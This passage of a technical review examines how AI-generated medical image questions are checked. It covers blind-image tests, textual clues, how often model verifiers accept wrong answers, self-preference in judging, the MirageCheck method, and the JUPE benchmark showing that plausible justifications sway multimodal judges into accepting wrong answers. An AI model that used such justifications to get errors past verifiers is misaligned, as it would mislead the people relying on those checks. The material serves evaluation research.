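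Both filters run before a question exists, so neither can check whether the question will need the image. The team left that check to the generator, which they prompted to return "invalid" if the text alone would be enough. *OphIn-500K* (2026), a set of eye-image questions taken from online videos, has a similar rule, the "Pixel Test", which requires a question to be answerable "purely by pointing to pixels on a screen". But its generator applies the rule to a written list of visual facts.

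Such instructions help only if the generator can recognize a question whose wording reveals the answer, and the hair dye item got through. To measure the problem, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues replaced every image in their 1,500-item test set with a blank one. The accuracy of five models fell from 51–79% to 39–59%, with each model keeping about three-quarters of its original score. Random guessing would score roughly 28% if the test set has the same mix of two-, four- and five-option questions as the training data. The team concludes that models "occasionally" recover the answer from the text, which understates these results.

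A specialist in internal medicine reviewed 100 cases and found every one answerable from the evidence shown. But none of the five review questions was about whether the image was necessary.

### Removing or swapping the image

The blank-image test is one version of a counterfactual test, in which a model answers the same question under changed conditions. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study from the Cohere Labs research community, compared three: the real image, a plain grey square, and an image from a different question in the same set. They used 100 questions from each of four well-known test sets. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any medical training:

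| Test set | Real image | Grey square | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| SLAKE | 60% | 53% | 43% |
| VQA-RAD | 54% | 44% | 45% |
| PathVQA (microscope slides) | 62% | 48% | 62% |

The results on PMC-VQA are consistent with questions that depend on the image. Each question has four options, and without the right image the model does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. This may be because PMC-VQA excludes questions that a text-only model could answer. On PathVQA, the model did as well with a random slide as with the correct one, although with 100 questions the true difference could be as much as 13 points. Zafar and colleagues read the model's 48% score with a grey square as a sign of clues in the text, but guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, which makes the score harder to interpret.

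The team also tested a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on image questions. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, 58.8% against 56.5%, but it changed its answer for only 39.8% of questions when the image changed, down from 48.2%. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because the new image sometimes calls for the same answer. For example, if the question is whether the lungs are normal, the answer should be yes for any healthy patient. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that 60% of the model's answers ignore the image. Swapping the image is informative about a single question only if the original correct answer would be wrong for the new image.

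Sometimes a model's explanation shows that something is wrong. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the study, describes a question that asked whether a liver was normal but came with a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The image-trained model declined to answer. A version trained only on text said that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, then called the liver normal.

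How the image is removed also affects the result, as does the wording of the prompt. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), one image-trained model answered 54.8% of questions correctly with no image and 48.8% with a wrong one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on three benchmarks than when they asked the question without saying so. A filter that tells the model the image is missing will therefore probably catch fewer questions that can be answered from the text alone.

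Even with the better wording, a verifier can miss patterns that run through a whole dataset. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, without the images, on questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 chest X-ray questions. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat every leading image model they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. A developer can run the same test on a new dataset by training a text-only model on one part and testing it on the rest.

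### Where the clues are

Both the stem and the options can contain clues to the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical multiple-choice questions with images in *MedQA-MM*. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, stem and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options.

The team then edited the options to remove clues while keeping the same correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when they evened out options where the correct one had been noticeably longer or more detailed. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options, and by 4.8 points when they removed location phrases that had appeared only in the correct option. Some of the loss may come from wrong options that became more convincing in other ways. Still, the results suggest that developers can repair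 some questions that contain such clues instead of discarding them.

People may not notice when a question's text hints at its answer. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), graders classified only 15 of 286 questions (5.2%) as answerable from the text alone. They counted a question only if its text reliably determined the answer, but a model can raise its score with much weaker hints.

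### Why one blind run is a weak test

The obvious filter is to ask a model each question without the image and drop the ones it gets right. With five options, though, a model that guesses at random will be right one time in five, so this filter discards 20% of the questions that truly need the image. Using several models makes the loss larger if a single correct answer is enough to drop an item. With three independent guessers, it is

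$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

or about 49%.

B-Clean, a filter by Asadi and colleagues, drops every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option questions, three models answered 877, 984 and 758 correctly without images, and the filter left 514. If the models had guessed at random on the image-dependent questions, all three would have missed about 51% of them. The set would then have started with about 1,000 such questions, and lucky guesses would have removed nearly half. Real models share habits and often make the same guess, so the actual loss was probably smaller. Asadi and colleagues intended the filter for comparing models on a common set of questions, where such losses matter less than they do in building a dataset.

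A single run also makes the opposite mistake. If a clue lets the model find the answer 60% of the time, 40% of such questions stay in. Repeating the question reduces the role of luck. Suppose the filter asks five times and drops an item only after at least four correct answers. If the model's chance of success on each run is p, the chance of dropping the item is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| Chance of answering correctly without the image | Dropped after one run | Dropped after at least four correct runs of five |
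|---|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 20% | 0.7% |
| 60% (partial clue) | 60% | 34% |
| 90% (answer nearly given away) | 90% | 92% |

The stricter rule protects almost all of the good questions, but it lets through more of those with partial clues.

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent guess, which is often untrue. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no image. It would therefore answer correctly for nearly every normal scan in all five runs, and reordering the options would not help because it chooses that option for its content. A filter based on this model would delete the questions about normal scans and keep those about abnormal ones, which would create a new clue to the answers. Pairing each question with two scans that have different answers avoids this, since a model that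 always gives the same answer can be right about only one of them.

### What survives a blind test

An item passes the blind test when the model, answering without the image, gives an answer that differs from the key. If the question's text makes the true answer obvious but the key is wrong, the model's correct answer won't match the key, and the item will look as if it needs the image. A blind test can therefore raise the share of wrong keys in a dataset even while it removes questions that can be answered without the image.

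Wang and colleagues' filtered set of 1,000 questions gives some reason for concern. Without images, models score 5.2% on it, far below the 20% or so expected from random guessing, so the filtering has favoured questions on which models' first guesses are wrong, as well as removing textual clues. With the images, models score only 26.6%. The team classified 70 wrong answers and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the questions or data. There is no equivalent count for the unfiltered questions, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed to these problems.

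Blind tests also pass questions whose answers are written on the image. Wang and colleagues found 65 high-risk cases in which visible text revealed the answer or strongly narrowed it down. Such questions need the image, but a model can answer them by reading the text, without any medical interpretation. Arrows and circles are less direct because they may point to the finding without naming it. When the team erased such marks from 200 images, one model's accuracy fell by 3.75 points, while others lost little.

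### What region marks add

Some datasets record where the relevant finding is, with a box, an outline or a segmentation label that assigns each pixel to a structure. If these marks are stored separately and not drawn on the image, a verifier can use them to test whether the answer depends on the right part of the image, which removing the whole image cannot show. The verifier can cover only the marked area and ask the question again, then do the same with an area of the same size elsewhere. If only the first change affects the answer, the model was relying on the marked area.

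Even when a region of the image is marked, answering the question may not require looking at it. Xi and colleagues gave their generator the diagnosis of an outlined region but not the image, and they acknowledge that it can produce questions answerable from medical knowledge alone. Its questions tend to be about features typical of a diagnosis, such as a lesion's shape, rather than features of the particular scan, such as whether the lesion is larger than the structure next to it. In their audit, experts therefore checked whether each sampled question required looking at the marked region.

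Marks also let ordinary code score an answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model must draw a box around what has changed between two X-rays. The score is the area its box shares with the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The best existing model scored 24%.

The reference boxes need checking too. One of the team's printed examples concerns a newly enlarged heart, and its box runs horizontally from 22 to 112 pixels. No coordinate in the printed examples exceeds 223, which suggests that the images are 224 pixels wide. The box would then lie entirely in the left half of the image, but most of the heart is in the right half of a standard frontal X-ray.

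## How often does a model accept a wrong answer about a medical image?

A question can depend on its image and still have the wrong answer marked as correct. If no caption or report settles the answer, the verifier must judge it from the image alone. Developers who rely on a verifier in this situation assume that a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one.

### When checking is easier than answering

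The assumption holds for equations and Sudokus. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits. But someone who doesn't know which enzyme a drug blocks can't tell whether a proposed answer is right, so the assumption fails for questions like that.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar divide among 37 text-only language models on nine sets of problems. They calculated what they call verifier gain, the amount by which accuracy rises if one keeps only the answers that the verifier accepts:

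$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

A verifier that accepts answers at random has a gain of zero. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science or everyday facts, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving one.

Questions about scans are mostly like the knowledge questions. To check that a scan shows a lesion in the left kidney, a model has to find the kidney and recognize the lesion, which is what the first model had to do.

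A proposed answer can still help by narrowing the search. A reader who overlooked a small fracture may see it at once when someone points to it. But "no fracture" gives the checker no specific place to look, and an answer that names a lesion where there is none helps only if the checker can recognize normal tissue. Researchers therefore have to measure how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

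### Six small models and their own answers

Jin and colleagues used an audit called VeriMap to measure how often models accept wrong answers about medical images. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most had four to eight billion parameters, and three of the six had medical training. Each model wrote short answers to questions from five datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

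A text-only language model then marked each answer against the dataset's reference answer. Marking against a reference is the easier of the two judging tasks, and a human expert agreed with the model's marks on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

For the harder task, the team returned each answer unchanged to the model that had written it, in a new conversation that included the image and question but not the reference. The model had to reply "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", then give a confidence level and a brief explanation.

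In this test, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average and gave the wrong verdict on 48.5% of all answers. They accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

For comparison, 41.2% of the answers were right in a sample of 6,000 that the team used for a later experiment, so a verifier that rejected every answer in it would be wrong 41% of the time.

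The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, the false rejection rates are calculated from the other two columns:

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 77% | 17% | 53% |
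| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 53% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 92% | 3% | 53% |

The models differ much more in how readily they reply "CORRECT" than in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, so its acceptance is very little evidence that an answer is right. Phi-4 accepted half as many wrong answers but rejected more than a third of the right ones. Medical training didn't give a clear advantage.

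If the average rates applied to the sample of 6,000, keeping only the answers the verifier accepted would raise the share of right answers from 41% to roughly 45%.

The test provides only limited evidence about dataset verifiers. The models were small and were not given a caption or report, which many pipelines supply. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to answer before working through the image. Some of the reference answers are probably wrong, so the audit may have counted some correct acceptances as false.

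Jin and colleagues also compared medical with everyday images. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical sets. This fits the argument about checking, but the team did not match the sets for difficulty, so the medical questions may have been harder.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to catch

A model that checks its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. To test this, Jin and colleagues took 20,394 wrong answers from six models and had each model judge all of them, without saying which model had written each one. This gave 122,364 verdicts. Since every answer was wrong, any verdict that accepted one was an error.

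Some models accept almost anything, and some write wrong answers that would convince any verifier. The team fitted a statistical model that allows for both tendencies to estimate how much the odds of acceptance rose when a verifier judged its own wrong answer. The odds rose for all six models, by factors ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma.

Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives 3.5, or a 78% chance of acceptance, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives 12.8, or a 93% chance.

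Part of the effect is unsurprising, because a model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer. The statistical model adjusts for how readily each verifier accepts answers to each question, but may not remove this difference completely.

Another possible reason is that models favour their own answers, right or wrong. The team checked this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but the difference was clear for only three of the six models. It was about zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, so a general preference for its own answers could explain much of MedGemma's result.

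Related models share some of these weaknesses. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver. A verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to its own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

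A better generator may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to difficult mathematics problems, compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers. All three caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in solutions by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own solutions.

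### Larger models and other families

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including commercial models much more capable than those in VeriMap. The study is mainly about explanations, but in its baseline condition the judges saw only the image, the question and an answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers. The medical questions came from VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA, and the published percentages imply 47 wrong answers and 30 right ones.

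| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 10% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77% | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (its own answers) | 83% | 0% | 59% |
| Average of all 14 judges | 64% | 25% | 56% |

The average balanced accuracy is close to the 55% in VeriMap. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better than the rest, but it was tested on only 47 wrong answers, so its actual false acceptance rate could be from about 28% to 55%.

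These figures probably understate what the larger models can do, because Cai and colleagues ran every commercial judge at its lowest reasoning setting. They had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended reasoning, yet with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 accepted 72% of the wrong answers to those questions.

Asking a model to reason before judging doesn't always help. When the team told six smaller open models to think step by step, the models' average rating of wrong answers rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

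The judges did far better on easy questions. On a separate set of medical, chart and everyday images, they answered 93% of the questions correctly themselves and rejected 84% of the wrong answers. This fits the idea that checking an answer takes the same ability as answering the question. But GPT-5.4 mini had written those wrong answers on purpose, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than unintended ones.

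Cai and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between families, because they repeated part of the test with answers from Gemini 3 Flash. The next table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, across medical, chart and everyday images:

| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.4 mini | Answers by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 69% |
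| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 58% |

All four GPT and Gemini judges accepted wrong answers more often when they came from their own family. The Qwen judges, which belong to neither family, accepted wrong answers from both at almost the same rate, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard. The sets are small, with 96 and 50 wrong answers, and only the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly larger than chance would produce. The pattern supports choosing a verifier from another family, but most of the GPT and Gemini judges still accepted more than half of the other family's wrong answers.

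### Looking harder and answering again

Making a verifier rely more on the image should help if it accepts wrong answers because it neglects the image. Jin and colleagues first tested whether this was the cause by replacing each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and question type. If an acceptance didn't depend on the image, the verifier should still accept the answer after the swap. It still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before, compared with 70.4% of the correct ones, so false acceptances depended on the image about as much as true ones did. As in other swap tests, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

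The team then directed the models to the relevant structures, using the boxes that SLAKE provides around them. Marking the box on the image reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to the box reduced them by 13.7 and 23.8 points. The models accepted fewer answers overall but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only 194 pairs of model and question, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

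CausalLens and ClearSight, two published methods that strengthen the image's influence while a model writes its verdict, did not help either. Their balanced accuracy averaged about 55%, slightly below that of ordinary verification.

Another possible cause is that the proposed answer sways the verifier. In 255 cases where Phi-4 had accepted an answer, the team then proposed a different answer to the same question about the same image. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%). The two answers were "yes" and "no" in 68 of the 255 cases, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those.

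A model still misses most wrong answers when it solves the question again with the original answer hidden and the two answers are compared. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a follow-up on 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were right. As a check, answering again accepted about 90% of wrong answers, more than asking the model whether the answer was right.

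Some of this repetition may come from the procedure. In at least one of these tests, the model answered again with the original prompt at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest next word. It was running almost the same calculation twice, so it would tend to get the same result.

Poor vision is only part of the problem. In another experiment, five models judged whether a structure's centre lay to the left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it. Without help, 54.8% of their readable verdicts were right. That share rose to only 60.4% when the team supplied the relevant coordinate, which the models just had to compare with the midpoint. Models this weak at using a stated fact will verify answers poorly even when they see the image correctly.

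### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, replaces the general question of whether an answer is correct with a narrower one about what the image shows. It checks only answers that the model has already accepted, and the same model carries out every step in separate conversations.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The proposed answer is "pleural effusion", fluid in the same space, and the model has wrongly accepted it. MirageCheck first has the model answer the question again without seeing the proposed answer, and this time it replies "pneumothorax". Three steps follow:

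1. **Contrast.** The model receives both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Is the space beside the lung brighter or darker than the lung?" Fluid looks bright on an X-ray and air looks dark.
2. **Measure.** The model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records that the space is darker. This observation is now fixed.
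3. **Bind.** The model receives the observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which one it had accepted. It picks the answer that fits better, "pneumothorax". Since this is not the proposed answer, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

The new answer only helps to identify what to look for and doesn't count against the old one, so it can be useful even if it is also wrong.

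The strongest competing method was Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), in which the model writes down what it expects or sees before it reads the proposed answer. These are the averages over the six models, in percent:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy: ordinary | SGV | MirageCheck | False acceptance: ordinary | SGV | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 53.5 | 56.1 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 58.1 | 32.4 |
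| VQA-RAD | 55.4 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 73.6 | 62.1 | 42.3 |
| SLAKE | 59.7 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 44.8 |
| PMC-VQA | 57.0 | 60.9 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 36.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 52.0 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 76.1 | 56.4 | 42.2 |

Across the five datasets, MirageCheck had a balanced accuracy of 61.24%, compared with 57.78% for SGV, and accepted 39.51% of wrong answers, compared with 58.89% for SGV. Its advantage is smaller in the results by model, where balanced accuracy is 59.8% compared with 57.3%, and false acceptance is 44.8% compared with 59.4%. The two sets of results should agree because they average the same 30 combinations. The abstract reports a 14.6-point reduction in false acceptance, which matches the results by model.

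The rates in the table imply that MirageCheck also rejected 38% of right answers, compared with 16% for ordinary verification and 26% for SGV. Added strictness alone doesn't explain its higher balanced accuracy, because changing acceptances to rejections at random would push balanced accuracy towards 50%. But a developer who used MirageCheck as a filter would lose more than a third of the sound items.

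On MedXpertQA, MirageCheck rejected about 58% of wrong answers and 54% of right ones, so it made checking stricter but distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The models answered few of these questions correctly, so they may not have known which visual feature to look for. Jin and colleagues also say that the method cannot help when the answer depends on a patient's history or laboratory results, and expert-level questions often involve both.

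It isn't entirely clear where the improvement comes from. The Contrast step starts from a disagreement between two answers, but the model usually repeats its error when it answers again. On PMC-VQA, a simpler test that withdrew every acceptance where the second answer disagreed with the first lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. So many of MirageCheck's corrections must involve answers that the simpler test treated as consistent, and the description of the steps doesn't cover that case.

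The method also uses many model calls. It averaged 9.17 per answer on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, although the steps described above, including the original verdict, account for only five.

A test on PathVQA supports one part of the design, which is hiding the two competing answers from the model during the Measure step. Showing them raised false acceptance by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). An observation is apparently more useful if the model makes it before seeing the answers.

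### What happens when verdicts become feedback

Some systems use a verifier's verdict to improve answers as well as to filter them. Jin and colleagues tested this on 6,000 answers, running five rounds with ordinary verification and five with MirageCheck. In each round, the verifier judged the current answer, and the model that had written it tried again using the verdict and explanation.

With ordinary verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct, because the model got little prompting to revise an error once the verifier had endorsed it.

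The wording of the feedback may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. The prompt asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which could lead a model to abandon an answer that was already right.

With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The verifier accepted 42.7% of initially wrong answers at least once during the five rounds, compared with 87.7% under ordinary verification. Better verdicts therefore prevented the loss of accuracy but didn't produce a net gain, perhaps because a model told that its answer is wrong still has to find the right one. MedGemma was an exception, accepting more of its initially wrong answers with MirageCheck than under ordinary verification on three of the five datasets.

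The same thing can happen when a dataset pipeline sends rejected items back to the generator for rewriting. A wrong item that passes the first round is never rewritten, and every rewrite gives a rejected item another chance to pass. If the verifier accepts 71% of wrong items and its verdicts are independent, an item that stays wrong has a 92% chance of being accepted within two rounds.

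## What sways a judge besides the image?

Generated items often reach the verifier with text attached, such as the generator's reasoning, a justification of the key, or the caption the item was written from. This text usually supports the key, whether the key is right or wrong. Cai and colleagues measured its influence on judges with a benchmark called JUPE, which keeps the image, question and answer the same and changes only the explanation next to the answer. The judge is not given a reference answer.

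### The same answer with and without an explanation

JUPE's main set has 180 questions: 77 about medical images, 46 about charts, and 57 about pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered them all and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then assessed each answer both by itself and with different kinds of accompanying text. These included the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, its rewrite of that reasoning to be persuasive, and a justification of 80 to 100 words that it wrote afterwards. The controls were generic text that would fit any question and reasoning from a different question.

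| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification misled judges as much as deliberate persuasion. The persuasive texts came in 41 styles, and the more rhetorical ones were no more effective than the others, so filtering out manipulative wording would probably not help. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning from another question made them much stricter, so the effect seems to come from support for the particular answer rather than extra text alone.

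Explanations also overturned some confident verdicts. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a supporting explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time. Adding generic text instead did so only 10% of the time.

The result doesn't depend on one model's writing style, since justifications written by Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same effect. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, because human reviewers agreed with only 93% of the answer keys in a sample of 59. Such errors would affect the rates more than the differences between conditions, because every condition used the same answers.

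With a justification, the share of wrong answers the judges caught fell by 12.7 points, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose by 10.7 points. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

In a dataset with fewer errors, accuracy would even rise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are wrong and the average rates in the table apply. Without explanations, the verifier keeps 58 wrong items and 690 correct ones. With justifications, it keeps 70 wrong items and 787 correct ones. Its accuracy rises from 73% to 82%, but 12 more wrong items enter the dataset. A team that reports only overall accuracy would count this as progress, so it should report results for wrong and correct items separately.

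### Discriminability and criterion

A judge can reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at recognizing them or because it has become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. Discriminability (d′) measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from correct ones. The decision criterion (c) measures how strongly it leans towards rejecting or accepting. Both come from the two rejection rates:

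$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{correct}})$$

$$c = \frac{z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{correct}})}{2}$$

Here R is the share of answers that the judge rejects, taken separately for wrong and correct answers, and z converts that share into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The value of d′ is 0 when the judge rejects wrong and correct answers equally often. The value of c is 0 when the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and negative when the judge leans towards acceptance.

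Two of the commercial judges show why both measures matter. These are their results without explanations:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 61.5% (z = 0.29) | 35.4% (z = −0.37) |
| Correct answers rejected | 9.5% (z = −1.31) | 9.5% (z = −1.31) |
| Discriminability | 0.29 + 1.31 = 1.60 | −0.37 + 1.31 = 0.94 |
| Criterion | (0.29 − 1.31) / 2 = −0.51 | (−0.37 − 1.31) / 2 = −0.84 |

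GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both lean towards acceptance, GPT-5.4 more so. GPT-5.4 is also worse at telling the answers apart, so making it stricter would help only a little. If its criterion moved to 0 and its discriminability stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would rise from 63% to 68%, still well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76%.

Explanations mainly shifted the criterion, which moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges, by an average of 0.39 to 0.45. With a justification, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B's criterion fell from −0.53 to −1.30, and it rejected 18% of wrong answers instead of 41%. Its discriminability rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.74, because it also rejected far fewer correct answers.

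Average discriminability barely changed, although the uncertainty allows for a modest gain or loss. Reading an explanation could help a judge tell correct answers from wrong ones, since a wrong answer might come with weaker reasoning. In JUPE, explanations gave little such help, presumably because GPT-5.4 mini's explanations were about as convincing for wrong answers as for correct ones.

The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Luna's discriminability rose by 0.50 with an explanation, but it also rose by 0.29 with generic text, so much of the gain may be unrelated to the explanation's content.

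### Results on medical images

On the medical questions, the judges rejected 36.5% of wrong answers without an explanation. They rejected 27.1% with a justification and 25.1% with the original reasoning, a drop of 9 to 11 points. The results for each judge, in percent, are:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: no text | Justification | Reasoning | Correct answers rejected: no text | Justification |
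|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 74 | 66 | 20 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 28 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28 | 34 | 34 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 32 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 57 | 21 | 26 | 67 | 30 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 47 | 34 | 38 | 47 | 43 |
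| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40 | 15 | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 38 | 26 | 26 | 33 | 13 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 36 | 21 | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 34 | 26 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34 | 21 | 15 | 33 | 10 |

The average drop comes entirely from the open-weight models, which together rejected 40% of wrong answers without text and 22% with a justification. The commercial judges rejected 31% and 34%, respectively. With only 47 wrong answers, small differences for a single judge mean little, but all eight open-weight judges rejected fewer wrong answers with either kind of explanation.

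Justifications can sway commercial judges too. On pictures that tend to mislead models, their average rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 47% to 38% when a justification was included. Most of them already accepted so many wrong medical answers without a justification that adding one could turn fewer rejections into acceptances.

Developers often use open-weight models as verifiers because they can run them on large datasets without paying for each call. Huang and colleagues' main verifier, for example, is an older Qwen model. JUPE didn't test that version, but every Qwen judge it did test lost more than a third of its ability to catch wrong medical answers when given a justification.

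### Planted errors are easier to catch

Without explanations, the judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.4 mini deliberately gave to 70 easy questions, compared with 42.4% of its natural errors on the main set.

| Judge | Natural errors rejected | Planted errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 93.9% |
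| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 93.9% |

The gap may come from the easier questions, the deliberate errors or both, but in any case it flatters a verifier.

Planted errors are appealing for testing because the developer knows which items are wrong without asking a clinician. A team that validated GPT-5.4 mini this way would conclude that it misses one error in five, but it actually misses more than four in five of its own natural errors. The test could also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on planted errors, but on natural ones Gemini 3.1 Pro catches more and wrongly rejects far fewer correct answers (9.5% versus 27.4%).

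The judges could answer nearly all of the easy questions themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection rate on these questions from 84% to 77%.

### What a warning in the prompt repairs

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations. These are the averages, in percent:

| Addition to the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
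|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown, no addition | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Explanation shown, no addition | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4 | 14.3 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

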